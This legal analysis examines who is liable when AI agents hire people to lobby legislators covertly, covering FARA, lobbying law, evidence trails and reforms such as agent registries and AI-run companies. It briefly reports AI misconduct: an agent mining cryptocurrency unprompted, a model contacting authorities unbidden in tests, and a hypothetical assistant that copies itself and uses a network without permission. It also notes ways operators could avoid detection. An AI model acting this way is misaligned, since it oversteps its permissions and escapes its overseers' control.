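| The AI agent goes beyond a lawful request | No | No | No | Depends on knowledge |
| The operator asks for a crime | Yes | No | Possibly, for criminal negligence | Depends on knowledge |
| Nobody can identify the operator | No | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| A group gives the instructions | Depends on intent | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
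| Several AI agents work together | Depends on intent | No | Very unlikely | Depends on knowledge |

Krook counts one combination in which someone is clearly liable, ten in which liability depends on knowledge, intent or negligence, and nine in which the party is not liable. Those totals match the table only if the ten include the entries marked "unlikely" and the nine include those marked "very unlikely".

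The count makes the gap look larger than it is. Five of the nine negative results are for the AI agent, which no one could punish anyway. Of the 15 combinations involving people or companies, four are negative. One of those four, the unidentified operator, is a problem of evidence. If the police found him and proved that he had asked for the crime, he would be as guilty as the operator in the second scenario. A negative result for one party also does not mean that nobody is guilty, since the worker may have known what she was doing.

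The AI system's lack of legal personhood does not excuse a person who does know. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had told a chatbot companion of his plan, and it had replied, "That's very wise." The judge accepted that the chatbot had encouraged him, but also found that he had intended to kill before those conversations, and sent him to prison. Krook argues that a human who had encouraged him in the same way would probably have been guilty too. Likewise, if an AI system talked the unpaid man who speaks with it every evening into a crime, he would be guilty and the system would not.

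### How much of the gap remains?

Wilful blindness, which treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge, would cover some workers and operators. A worker who felt banknotes through the envelope and chose not to look might count as knowing what it held, and Krook accepts that a "don't ask questions" approach can make a hired worker guilty. An operator who told the AI agent to get the legislator's vote and never to explain how would face a similar risk. But wilful blindness requires the person to have suspected the crime, so it wouldn't cover an association that expected a weekly summary.

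Recklessness means consciously ignoring a serious and unjustified risk, and it is enough for some crimes, such as many forms of manslaughter. If an operator read reports that an AI agent had sent two people into dangerous buildings but left it running, and a third person died, the operator might be guilty. Criminal negligence doesn't require the operator to have noticed the risk, but the carelessness must be extreme. Krook objects to relying on negligence mainly because operators cannot foresee everything an autonomous system will do. That objection will weaken as misbehaviour by AI systems becomes better known. Krook cites an AI agent at Alibaba that began mining cryptocurrency during training without being prompted to.

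These rules mostly cover death and physical danger. They do little about bribery, fraud or failure to register as a foreign agent, which usually require intent or knowledge. The gap is therefore widest for the crimes that someone sent to influence a legislator is most likely to commit.

The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Aiding and Abetting (18 U.S.C. § 2(b))* covers a defendant who "puts in motion" an essential part of the offence, but only if the defendant acted wilfully. Switching on an AI agent would therefore not be enough by itself.

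An operator who intended one crime may also escape liability for a worse one. Krook suggests that an English operator who foresaw that a more serious crime of the same kind was possible would be liable for it, but he relies on a 1985 decision that the UK Supreme Court rejected in *R v Jogee* (2016). Foresight is now only evidence of intent, so the gap in English law is somewhat wider on this point than Krook suggests.

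An operator's legal position changes once it discovers what its AI agent is doing. If the association learned on Tuesday that its agent was offering bribes and let it continue until Friday, its staff would find it hard to deny intending Friday's bribe.

### Should the worker be liable anyway?

Krook proposes strict liability, meaning liability without proof of a guilty mind, for operators and hired workers who take risks that are common knowledge. Krook also proposes making it a separate offence to knowingly bypass an AI system's safeguards, but recognises that this could burden legitimate researchers. Developers would face strict liability for serious harm to society as a whole. Krook rejects punishing the AI system, since its operator could open a new account and start again.

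Krook's proposal for operators borrows from England's Animals Act 1971, under which the keeper of a dangerous species must pay for the damage it does, whether or not the keeper was careless. Someone who released an AI agent known to be dangerous would likewise be responsible for what it did. Krook concedes that foreseeability would probably still matter in practice. If an AI agent had never misbehaved, its operator would have no reason to think it dangerous and would not be liable. The proposal would therefore not cover the hardest case, a well-behaved system that unexpectedly organises a crime.

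The argument for including workers is that they may be the only people the police can find. Krook notes that this gives the authorities a strong incentive to pursue them. Something similar happened with a self-driving car. After one of Uber's test vehicles killed a pedestrian in 2018, Arizona prosecutors declined to charge the company but later charged the safety driver. Mukherjee and Chang use the case to argue that blame can fall on the nearest person regardless of how much control that person had.

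Strict liability would punish people who could not have known about the crime. A worker who receives one ordinary-looking errand from a stranger can't discover the rest of the plan by being careful, so she could protect herself only by refusing such work. English judges have long been uneasy about this kind of law. In *Sweet v Parsley* (1970), the House of Lords quashed the conviction of a teacher whose tenants had, without her knowledge, smoked cannabis in a farmhouse she let to them.

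Elsewhere in the paper, Krook suggests a milder rule, that workers should have to take reasonable care when they deal with AI agents. For example, a worker would have to ask about a huge transfer of money before accepting it. This is better because it would spare the woman who delivered an ordinary envelope. Strict liability makes more sense for operators, who can limit an AI agent's spending and require approval before it hires anyone. Even for them, fines would be easier to justify than prison.

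Mukherjee and Chang would keep existing criminal offences but improve the evidence used to prove them. They propose that courts examine an AI system's goals, its ability to predict consequences and its safeguards, then trace these back to the people who chose them. This could expose an operator who designed an AI agent to break the law while keeping his own instructions vague. It would not, and should not, make a careful operator guilty.

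### Causing someone else's failure to register

Suppose a foreign ministry conceals its identity with an invented American account name, and its AI agent hires the woman to lobby. She may have to register under FARA, but she commits no crime if she doesn't know whom she works for, because the offence requires wilfulness. Could the official who set this up be guilty of causing her failure to register?

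The Second Circuit's *United States v. Ruffin* (1979) suggests he could. Ruffin owned a condemned building in Brooklyn and persuaded a friend, who ran a federally funded programme for young mothers, to rent it. The programme paid him $115,000. The fraud statute covered only people connected with a funded agency, and Ruffin had no such connection. The jury acquitted his friend, but the court upheld Ruffin's conviction because § 2(b) covers someone who causes an innocent person to do what only that person could be punished for doing directly. On this reasoning, the official could be guilty even if he himself had no duty to register.

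Prosecutors have already combined § 2 with FARA. The Justice Department (2018) charged the political consultant Paul Manafort with causing lobbying firms to act for Ukraine's government without registering. According to the indictment, he and an associate arranged for a Belgian organisation to pose as the client, and the associate gave the firms a statement, signed by the organisation, that falsely denied government control. Some of the firms' employees realised the organisation was not the real client, so they were less innocent than the woman would be. Manafort pleaded guilty to conspiracy charges and prosecutors dropped five other counts, as the IELR Blog reports, so no court ruled on the charge of causing.

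Courts disagreed about a similar problem in banking. Banks must report cash deposits above $10,000, and some customers split their deposits so that the banks would not realise they had to report them. The Justice Department's 1988 brief, *Jaime Florez, Petitioner v. United States of America*, lists appeals courts that let prosecutors convict such customers under § 2(b) and others that refused because only the bank had a duty to report. Congress settled the matter in 1986 by making it an offence to cause a bank to fail to report. FARA appears to contain no equivalent offence for foreign principals, so the official's lawyers could rely on the courts that refused.

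The official might instead have the woman register under a false client name. The main dispute is then over what he must have known to be guilty. In the Third Circuit's *United States v. Curran* (1994), a coal executive had reimbursed employees for political donations, so campaign treasurers unknowingly reported the wrong donors. The court required proof that he knew of the treasurers' duty to report, tried to keep them from fulfilling it and knew that his conduct was unlawful. In 1999 the appeals court in Washington required only that the defendant knew the information was false and intentionally caused someone else to report it, according to the Federal Election Commission's summary, *USA v. HSIA*. An official who supplied an invented name for a filing in Washington would probably meet that standard.

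None of this helps prosecutors if there is no breach to cause. An association that divides its lobbying among 18 people at $200 each is not causing any of them to break the Lobbying Disclosure Act, because none of them has to register. An operator is also not guilty if its AI agent hired a lobbyist without being asked, because the operator did not wilfully cause anything. If an AI-run company hid its identity from a worker, prosecutors would need to find a human who had planned the concealment.

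If two humans planned the crime, they could be guilty of conspiring with each other, regardless of what the worker knew. In 2018 prosecutors charged the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company, and others with conspiring to defraud the United States by obstructing several agencies, including the one that enforces FARA. Employees posing as Americans online had recruited real Americans to stage political rallies, and had paid one to build a cage and another to play Hillary Clinton in a prison uniform. Prosecutors treated such recruits as unwitting in the indictment. A judge let the charge proceed against Concord, the company accused of funding the work, without requiring prosecutors to allege that Concord itself had broken FARA. Prosecutors dropped the charges against Concord in 2020, partly because it had no presence in the United States and was unlikely to face punishment.

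## Would anyone find out?

Probably no one would find out if the errand was cheap and looked ordinary. American authorities mostly learn about lobbyists and foreign agents from their own registrations, and they tend to catch people who haven't registered while investigating something else. An AI agent often leaves more written records than a human organiser would, but investigators need a reason to ask for them.

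If a foreign ministry's AI agent hired the woman in Washington, FARA would require her to register. If she didn't, the legislator's staff would remember her as an ordinary visitor, if at all, and the Justice Department would not know that she should have registered.

### How breaches come to light

The federal lobbying register depends on self-reporting. If a registered lobbyist misses a report, officials in Congress write to her, and after 60 days without an adequate answer they refer her to the U.S. Attorney's Office in Washington. That office had received 12,391 referrals for the filing years 2016 to 2025, according to *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), the Government Accountability Office's annual audit for Congress. In about 46% of these cases, the lobbyist had filed the missing report by December 2025. These checks cannot catch someone who never registered, because she has no reporting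 deadline to miss.

FARA has a similar weakness. *Justice Dept. Watchdog Confirms Unacceptable FARA Compliance*, from POGO, a group that monitors the federal government, describes decades of official reports about late filings and unused enforcement powers. It attributes part of the problem to the Justice Department's reliance on voluntary compliance. The department does ask for tips. *The Foreign Agents Registration Act* (Danilewitz, Chakravarty and colleagues, 2026) explains that a department brochure tells anyone who suspects an unregistered foreign agent to contact the FBI or the department's FARA Unit. But a legislator's aide would need some reason to be suspicious before sending a tip.

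Journalists sometimes uncover undisclosed lobbying arrangements. In August 2016, more than a year before prosecutors charged Paul Manafort, the Associated Press reported that he had secretly routed money to Washington lobbying firms.

Recent prosecutions have mostly involved conduct more conspicuous than a failure to register. Dale Bendler, a former CIA officer working as a contractor, admitted to mishandling classified material as well as secretly working for foreign clients, according to FARA.us' *FARA Enforcement Update 2025* (2025). Holtzman Vogel's *DOJ Tightens FARA Enforcement* notes that the charges against former congressman David Rivera included money laundering. At the trial of Linda Sun, a former New York State official, prosecutors presented evidence of more than $1 million in kickbacks and bribes. The jury could not agree on a verdict, and jury selection for a new trial is scheduled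 for January 2027.

Border checks can also lead to charges. The Justice Department's *Chinese ‘Businesswoman’ Indicted on Charges of Acting as a Foreign Agent* (2026) describes a Chinese citizen whom border officers encountered at Detroit's airport in September. On 1 December a grand jury charged her with acting as an unregistered foreign agent and lying to federal agents.

The $200 errand has none of these features. It involves no classified documents, no large payment and no border crossing.

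### What the lobbying audit can measure

For its 2025 audit, GAO randomly sampled 101 of the 71,497 quarterly reports that lobbyists filed for the year to June 2025. Auditors interviewed the lobbyists and asked for documents to support their reports.

In GAO's audit, lobbyists could provide documents supporting the income or expenses in an estimated 94% of reports, and documents supporting every individual lobbyist listed in an estimated 80%. The audit also suggests that about 22% of reports may not have properly disclosed a lobbyist's earlier government job. Lobbyists corrected nine of the 101 reports GAO reviewed after GAO contacted them. A missing document does not prove that a report was false, because the law does not require lobbyists to keep supporting documents.

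GAO could test political donations more rigorously because campaigns report them too. It compared 160 of the lobbyists' contribution reports with federal campaign finance data and estimated that 7% of all such reports omitted at least one donation. It had no equivalent data on organisations other than the client that help to fund and direct lobbying, so it had to rely on what the lobbyists said. Four lobbyists in the sample said they worked with such organisations, and one of them had not disclosed it. Disclosing these organisations could expose a software firm behind an AI-run company.

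The audit's good results apply only to people who file. The law does not require GAO to look for people who failed to register or to check whether registrants reported all their lobbying, and GAO did neither. It also excluded reports of less than $5,000 in income or expenses, so even if the woman completed 18 errands, registered and reported her $3,600, the auditors would not interview her.

### What the FARA data can show

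In 2025, Anderson, Blahuta and colleagues, a student team at Texas A&M University, examined FARA filings in *Data, Disclosure, and Discrepancies*. They combined the Justice Department's half-yearly reports for 2001 to 2021 with its downloadable registration data, then checked the result line by line against the originals. The two sets of records were so hard to compare that the team had to build four new datasets.

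The study found 86 registrants who used the word "lobbying" to describe their activities but had not chosen lobbying as their type of service. It also reports 9,355 registrants who chose lobbying but did not use the word. The second figure probably counts entries in the data rather than individual registrants, because the study identifies only 2,308 foreign agents since 2001.

Anderson and colleagues suspect that some registrants avoid certain terms to escape attention. The mismatches are weak evidence of this, because someone who reports "meetings with Senate staff" has disclosed lobbying without using the word. But inconsistent wording makes the register harder to search. A journalist looking for foreign agents directed by AI systems would have no field to filter by, and a search for "artificial intelligence" would mostly return people who lobby about AI.

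The study has the same blind spot as the GAO audit because its data come from people who registered.

### Who is left to look?

The U.S. Attorney's Office enforces the lobbying law with one full-time coordinator, three part-time paralegals and prosecutors assigned as needed. A full-time investigator retired in 2025, and the office planned to hire a replacement in 2026. Officials told GAO that their resources were adequate. Those resources may be enough for chasing late reports, which the office now does partly by automatic email, but they would not be enough if it had to search for unregistered lobbyists. Officials reported no civil or criminal enforcement actions against lobbyists in 2025.

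The FARA Unit has lost 60% of its attorneys and 40% of its analysts since mid-2024, according to the Justice Department's *FY 2027 Performance Budget*. The section that contains the unit also handles espionage and export controls. It went from 45 criminal prosecutors to 27 while its caseload stayed at about 1,500 matters. Agencies have an incentive to stress shortages when they ask for money, but these are specific staffing figures. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Admits ‘Unprecedented’ National Security Staffing Challenges* (2026) reported the fall in prosecutors when the department published the budget document in April.

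Danilewitz and colleagues found no significant new FARA prosecutions in 2025. Registrations still rose slightly, which suggests that established lobbying firms register for reasons other than fear of immediate prosecution. They have reputations to protect, and a later administration could pursue them because prosecutors normally have five years to bring charges. They also have lawyers, whereas someone who does odd jobs through a marketplace has probably never heard of FARA.

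Criminal cases are hard to prove even with enough staff. Arnold & Porter's *The FARA Bar Meets for ACI’s 7th National Forum on FARA* (2025) reports that specialists at a December 2025 conference discussed the difficulty of proving wilfulness and thought limited resources might make enforcement more selective.

Unregistered agents usually seem to register once they are found, but not always. In 2020 the Justice Department sent AJ+, an American affiliate of the broadcaster Al Jazeera, a letter telling it to register within 30 days. According to FARA.us, 1,879 days had passed without a registration or a lawsuit, and this was apparently the only such letter to have produced neither.

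States may fill part of the gap. Arkansas, for example, now has a register for people who represent China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and lets anyone file a complaint about a breach. The state can impose a penalty of up to $500, or $2,000 if the breach was wilful. But a complaint has to come from someone who knows or suspects whom the person represents.

### Fewer people who could talk

Secret arrangements between people often fail because one of them talks. An employee may object to the plan, a consultant may fall out with the client, or a defendant may cooperate in return for a shorter sentence.

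Using an AI agent reduces the number of people who know enough to help investigators. If the trade association's director uses one to recruit 18 strangers, the director may be the only person who knows the whole plan. If the agent departs from its instructions or runs a company, perhaps no person knows it. The woman has little reason to protect a stranger and could show investigators her messages, but they may identify the sender only by an invented account name.

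The AI system might conceivably report its operator. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, Claude Opus 4 sometimes contacted the authorities or the press when it found evidence of serious wrongdoing and its instructions encouraged it to act boldly. Investigators could hardly rely on this, because the tests involved flagrant misconduct, whereas a missing registration is hard to recognise without knowing who the client is and which exemptions apply.

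The company that provides the model is a more realistic source of tips. Anthropic detected the Chinese group that used Claude for hacking in 2025 through its own monitoring, closed the accounts and informed the authorities. But a request to summarise a bill, write talking points and book a meeting looks like normal office work, so it is less likely to raise suspicion than hacking.

The government can find people who run errands for a distant and disguised employer, as it did in North Korea's remote-worker schemes. North Korean computer specialists took remote jobs at American companies under false identities, and helpers in the United States kept the companies' laptops at home so that the specialists appeared to be working in the country. The Justice Department's budget document reports charges against ten of these helpers between May 2024 and September 2025, and the seizure of about 525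 laptops. Investigators in those cases had equipment to trace and employers that had been deceived, whereas the legislator's staff in the Washington errand lost only half an hour.

### What records would exist?

Once investigators suspect something, the woman's errand could be easier to reconstruct than a lobbyist's lunch conversation with a client, because several organisations may each hold part of the evidence.

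| Who holds the records | What they may contain | How long they last |
|---|---|---|
| AI provider | Prompts, answers, account details, internet addresses and billing | Often about 30 days for business customers, but policies and contracts vary |
| Operator | The AI agent's goal, its instructions and a log of its actions | As long as the operator chooses, unless it has a legal duty to preserve them |
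| Marketplace | The listing, messages, photographs and payment details | Depends on the site's policy |
| Bank or regulated payment company | Customer identities and transfers | Generally five years for records that anti-money-laundering rules cover |
| Worker | Messages, notes and photographs | Until she deletes them |

The AI provider's records are the most revealing and may disappear first. Some business customers can arrange for the provider to keep no prompts or answers. Consumer services usually keep a conversation until the user deletes it and then erase it within about a month, though they can keep some material longer. For example, under terms it announced in 2025, Anthropic may keep conversations flagged for breaking its rules for up to two years.

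A court can also order a provider to stop deleting conversation logs. In May 2025 a federal judge hearing the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve logs it would otherwise have deleted. That obligation ended in September 2025. Without such an order, a provider might delete logs years before the time limit for prosecution expires.

An operator can leave less evidence by downloading an open-weight model and running it on its own computers, so that no AI provider sees the prompts. The marketplace and payment records would remain, but they may not lead to a human, because the site's "human" and "agent" labels are unverified and American companies no longer have to report their beneficial owners.

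Small payments also attract little attention. American banks generally have to report suspicious transactions only if they involve at least $5,000, and money-transfer businesses only if they involve at least $2,000. The $200 fee is far below both thresholds. A cryptocurrency payment can leave a permanent public record, but investigators still have to connect the address to a person, usually through an exchange that has verified its customer's identity.

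### How investigators get the records

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 sets most of the rules for obtaining electronic records from American service providers. Investigators can use a subpoena to get basic account details, such as a customer's name, internet addresses and means of payment. For the content of messages, they normally get a warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that the records contain evidence of a crime. While they seek a warrant, they can tell the provider to preserve existing records for 90 days, and can renew that request once.

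Congress wrote the act for services that carry people's messages or store and process their data, and a conversation with a model doesn't fit neatly into either category. The big AI companies still generally ask for a warrant before they hand over conversations.

The need for probable cause is a serious obstacle in registration cases, because investigators would need evidence of wilfulness, and the best evidence may be in the logs themselves. Investigators have fewer options in a civil FARA case. Danilewitz and colleagues note that a 2016 audit by the Justice Department's inspector general attributed weak enforcement partly to the limited civil tools for compelling people to produce information.

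Logs could protect an operator or incriminate it. If the association had asked only for a weekly summary, that instruction would be its best evidence that it never wanted a lobbyist. If it had told the AI agent to win support for the bill without ever mentioning the association, the log would show that too. An association that uses AI agents would be sensible to keep its own copies of the logs.

### Are conversations with an AI system privileged?

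Attorney-client privilege usually does not protect a person's conversations with an AI system, because it covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice, and an AI system is not a lawyer. A related rule, the work-product doctrine, protects material that a party or its lawyer prepares for litigation. Two federal rulings from February 2026 reached different results in cases where people had used AI systems to prepare for litigation.

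In *United States v. Heppner*, a financier accused of fraud had used Claude to write about his possible defence and later sent the results to his lawyers. FBI agents found the documents when they searched his home. Judge Jed Rakoff in New York held that prosecutors could use them because Claude was not Heppner's lawyer, Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to disclose users' data to others, including the authorities, and Heppner had not acted on his lawyers' instructions. Rakoff suggested that the answer might have been different if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude.

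In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a woman was suing her former employer without a lawyer, and the company demanded her ChatGPT material. A federal magistrate judge in Michigan refused to make her hand it over, holding that the work-product doctrine protected it. He reasoned that ChatGPT is a tool, not a person, so using it did not amount to showing her work to an opponent.

Neither ruling would do much to protect the association's lobbying plans, because its instructions to the AI agent concern a bill, not a lawsuit, and the agent is not giving confidential legal advice on a lawyer's behalf. If the association's lawyer used the agent to work out whether the errand required registration, the lawyer's questions and the agent's answers might be privileged. But the $200 listing would not be, because the association's software sent it to a stranger.

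### Laws that make AI systems identify themselves

Some laws require people to be told when they are dealing with an AI system. Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, providers must design systems that interact directly with people to tell them they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The notice must come no later than the first interaction. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, although the EU postponed several other parts of the act.

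If the errand took place in Brussels, the woman should therefore learn that an AI agent is hiring her. The member of the European Parliament she then meets would not receive a notice, because the member is talking to a human. If the AI agent wrote to the member directly and answered the replies, Article 50 would probably require it to disclose that it is an AI.

California's bot law, in force since July 2019, is narrower. It prohibits using a bot online to deceive a person in California about the bot's artificial identity in order to encourage a commercial transaction or "influence a vote in an election". It might cover an AI agent that pretends to be human to hire a Californian worker. It probably does not cover one that writes to a state legislator about a bill, since a vote in the legislature is not normally a vote in an election. Even where the law applies, a clear statement that the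 account is a bot satisfies it, and the statement does not have to name the operator.

New York's 2025 law on AI companions covers the AI system that the unpaid man talks with every evening if it simulates a continuing personal relationship. The operator must remind him at least every three hours of continuous use that he is not talking to a human, but the law does not require any notice to the legislator he visits the next day.

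A notice that tells the woman software hired her, but doesn't name the operator, could even leave her worse off. She will find it harder to argue that she assumed there was an ordinary customer, and a court may ask why she didn't find out who was behind the account.

Article 50 also requires providers to mark AI-generated text so that other software can detect it, with some exceptions. The mark might survive if the woman forwarded the talking points by email. It would probably disappear if she retyped them, and nobody could detect it in what she said at the meeting.

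## Which reforms would identify someone who must answer?

Two fairly modest reforms, a statute that treats an AI agent's instructions as its operator's and a duty on marketplaces to check who the operator is, would together identify someone in most cases. They would help much less if the AI agent hired people outside a marketplace, or if nobody controlled it any more. More ambitious proposals would register AI agents, give them a new kind of company to run, or require developers to build them to refuse unlawful work. Contract law already contains a version of the first reform, and Delaware has a draft law on AI-run companies, but most of the other ideas come from academics and engineers.

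### Treating the instructions as the operator's

A legislature could treat any instruction, offer or payment from an AI agent as its operator's under lobbying and foreign-agent law. If the trade association's AI agent hired the woman in Washington unprompted, the association would be her client, and she would have to list it if she did enough work to register. No court would have to decide whether a request for a weekly summary amounted to permission to hire a lobbyist.

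The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act already does something similar for contracts. In 2024 the United Nations commission on trade law adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. The other party cannot rely on an action if they knew or should have known that the user could not reasonably have expected it. The woman knows nothing about the association's instructions, so she could probably rely on the offer. But a model law has no force until a country enacts it, and this one covers only contracts.

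Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that operators should expect their software to surprise them sometimes. Enough AI agents have publicly exceeded their instructions to make harm of that kind foreseeable, even if nobody can predict what a particular agent will do. The rule may therefore be less harsh than it seems on an operator whose software surprised it.

A better objection is that the rule would make the registers less accurate. They would list the association as having lobbied for the bill when it had wanted only a summary. A drafter could reduce the problem by letting the operator state on the record that it did not authorise the errand, while still naming it as the party responsible for the software. The rule should also attribute only the instruction to the operator, not a guilty mind, since otherwise it would bring in strict criminal liability of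 the kind Krook proposes.

The term "operator" would need a careful definition. If the association subscribes to a vendor's AI agent for its advocacy, each could claim that the other runs the agent. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), which Blycha and colleagues cite, a federal court in California allowed a claim to proceed that a company selling AI software for screening job applicants had acted as an employer's agent. A lobbying statute could avoid this dispute by making both the customer and the vendor answerable until one shows that the other gave the agent its goal.

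Even a well-drafted rule would not change the Lobbying Disclosure Act's thresholds, so the association could still avoid registering by dividing its tasks among enough people.

### Registering AI agents

An attribution rule is little use to someone who cannot find the operator. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* quotes an abstract in which the economist Shruti Rajagopalan tests five liability doctrines, including negligence and strict liability, on AI agents with no identifiable developer or deployer. All five fail because there is nobody to hold responsible. Rajagopalan doubts that legal personhood for the AI agent would fix this. For two thousand years, non-human legal persons, from corporations to Hindu idols and rivers, have acted through human officeholders whom the law can question, prosecute and replace, but an AI agent might have no such officeholder.

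Rajagopalan's alternative borrows six layers of regulation from aircraft, ships, drones, driverless cars and trucking companies. For the $200 errand, they might work like this:

1. Registration: the association enters its AI agent in a register under its own name.
2. Identification: the AI agent shows its registration number when it posts the listing.
3. Verification: the marketplace checks that the number is genuine.
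4. Financial responsibility: the association carries insurance or sets money aside for claims.
5. Traceability: records connect the AI agent, including later versions of it, to the association.
6. Suspension: an authority can order the AI agent to stop.

Most of this has precedents in transport regulation. For example, an American trucking company that carries ordinary freight between states must generally have at least $750,000 of liability coverage.

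*Agents, Inc* (Werbach 2026) proposes voluntary registration of AI agents in three tiers. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration also records defined facts about the agent, in return for legal protections. Full registration requires a surety bond, which guarantees that money will be available for claims, and a dispute-resolution contract that both people and software can read. Werbach expects the register to give insurers the information they need to cover AI agents, and expects the insurance market to sustain the system without government mandates.

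A bond would help the woman if the operator vanished before paying her, but she can hardly insist on one for an afternoon's work. An operator who wants to stay hidden has no reason to register, so voluntary schemes tend to attract the operators who are easiest to find anyway.

Privacy is another difficulty, because many people would not want every purchase their AI agent makes to carry their name. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a design from a workshop of 25 researchers, regulators and industry representatives. An independent registry would record which legal person stands behind each AI agent, while everyone else would see only a pseudonymous identifier, like a car's number plate. A business dealing with the agent could ignore the identifier, check that it exists, or ask for more information, such as what the agent has permission to do. The scheme could start without new legislation.

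This scheme would work well after a fraud or a cyberattack. It suits lobbying less well because the registry would release private details only through legal process after an AI agent had caused harm. The legislator's staff want to know whose views they are hearing before they act on them. A lobbying version would have to release the name whenever the law requires a client to be identified.

The IETF's *Agent Identity Registry System*, a working draft rather than an adopted standard, sets out how linked registries could give an AI agent a permanent identifier and issue credentials that others can check. Blycha and colleagues point out that current technical protocols can show that an AI agent exists and had permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it. Their own design would tie each registered agent to an identified legal person and check the agent's actions against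 the relevant law as it acts. They also believe most organisations now use AI agents that nobody in charge approved. An association could not register an agent it did not know about, and such agents are probably among the most likely to depart from its wishes.

### A company for AI systems to run

Registers depend on being able to tell where one AI agent ends and another begins. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a story set in 2030. A man lets an AI assistant improve his home internet connection, and it makes 17 copies of itself, which consult several other companies' models. Three months later the FBI arrives because one of these programs used a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the programs no longer exist, and none of the others accepts responsibility.

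Arbel, Goldstein and Salib separate two problems. "Thin" identity means connecting what an AI system did to a human who can answer for it. "Thick" identity means sorting AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can reward or punish the units themselves. They think the law will need both, because a careful human owner often cannot predict or supervise everything an AI system does.

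Their answer to both is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company run by AI systems and owned by identifiable humans. It could hold property, make contracts and be a party to lawsuits. The owner would give a secure digital key to a managing AI system, which could then issue limited permissions to other AI systems. One might be allowed to spend up to $100, and another only to read email. A bank or marketplace would check each permission against a public registry within a fraction of a second. An action would legally be the company's if, and only if, it was taken with a valid credential, and the company could not then object that a subordinate AI system had gone too far.

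This would change the outcome when an AI agent departs from its operator's wishes. If the agent used an A-corp's credentials to hire the woman, the A-corp would be her client, whatever the people at the association had wanted. Naming the A-corp seems more accurate than naming the association, and the A-corp's public ownership record would still lead to a human.

Arbel and colleagues are not entirely consistent about who could see that human's name. They would require a new A-corp to disclose its owners and to record any change publicly. But they compare what an AI agent must show in a transaction to a credit card, which a shop can check without learning who the customer is unless a court orders disclosure. A lobbyist would need the name to be public, since she may have to tell an official on the spot who her client is.

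The argument about thick identity is more speculative. AI systems need money and computing power to pursue almost any goal, and a court could take an A-corp's assets. The system in charge would therefore have a reason to obey the law and to share control only with systems that have the same goals. A-corps that chose badly would run out of money and disappear. According to the article, this requires only that AI systems behave in goal-directed ways, not that they fear or want anything.

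Competition of this kind eliminates companies that lose money, whether or not they break the law. An A-corp that defrauds its customers may well face ruinous lawsuits, but one that secretly lobbies for a profitable tax break, with little risk of investigation, could outlast its honest competitors. Thick identity therefore adds little for registration offences unless enforcement improves a great deal.

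Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, partly to encourage people to use the form. Courts could still make owners pay in some cases, for example if they had left the company without adequate funds. Hadfield and colleagues worry that legal personhood would let people escape liability by shifting it to an AI agent, and point out that existing law can already hold humans and companies responsible for what AI agents do.

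Even supporters of the A-corp accept that voluntary adoption would not be enough, because people who do illegal business often prefer not to know whom they are dealing with. They would eventually require AI agents to act through registered A-corps when taking significant actions in public. They also suggest a lighter rule for high-risk fields such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure. Their list does not include lobbying, so a legislature that copied it would leave the $200 errand outside the rule.

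### Delaware's draft law

A Delaware draft comes closest to putting these ideas into American law. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), dated 2 June, would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC) and test it in a "sandbox", a supervised 30-month programme that exempts participants from some state rules. An AI agent could be an AIC's legally recognised manager, according to Quinn's *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026).

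The draft would give officials considerable information and control. An applicant must name an individual as its contact, prove that it and the AIC have adequate capital, accept the jurisdiction of Delaware's courts, and swear that it can shut down the AI agent. The Secretary of State, who would administer the programme, could audit the applicant's relevant records, and the draft defines a record to include everything the AI agent receives or produces. If an AIC hired the woman, an auditor could read the talking points and the instructions that led to them.

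She would learn much less. The AIC's only member must be an entity formed in Delaware, and the draft's definition of an entity excludes individuals. Anyone who looked for the member would therefore find another company, possibly an LLC whose owners do not appear in public records. Members of the oversight committee must keep the programme's records confidential, and Quinn reports that many records would be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law. The draft identifies someone who must answer to the state, but not necessarily to the public.

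Supporters argued in Fortune (2026) that a recognisable legal identity creates "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach". Jenkins (2026), a commentator on corporate law, sees the proposal as a way to shield owners, and asks why anyone would want to protect the owners of a dangerous AI system from liability. Jenkins also mentions that Ann Lipton, on a business law professors' blog, doubts the shield would work. Whether the proposal would compensate victims or mainly shield owners probably depends on how much capital an AIC must hold. Nearly any sum would cover a $200 debt, but damages for a false accusation in the talking points could be far higher.

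The proposal had not become a bill by 19 November 2026, when Quinn described it as still a draft. Spotlight Delaware (2026) reported in June that it would likely be introduced in 2027. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that in October James Comer, who chairs the U.S. House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan.

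### Identity checks on marketplaces

A marketplace is a good place to check identity because the operator needs it to find a worker in the right city. Arbel and colleagues would require businesses and platforms to verify the credentials of AI agents they deal with, much as banks must verify their customers. They would also consider making a business that failed to check jointly liable for the harm. A simpler rule would require the site to verify the legal person behind an account before the account could post a paid task and, if that person was a company, a human who controls it. The site would then keep the listing, messages and payment details for, say, five years. This rule would not depend on A-corps or a new register.

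The United States already has a similar law for online shopping. Since June 2023, the INFORM Consumers Act has required marketplaces to verify the identity and bank details of sellers who make at least 200 sales of new goods, totaling at least $5,000, in a year. The EU's Digital Services Act contains a comparable duty for traders who sell to consumers. These laws protect buyers from anonymous sellers, but on an errand site the anonymous party is usually the buyer, so the site would have to verify buyers instead. The threshold would also have to be lower to cover a single $200 task. A legislature could require checks for every task that involves contacting a public official, whatever the fee.

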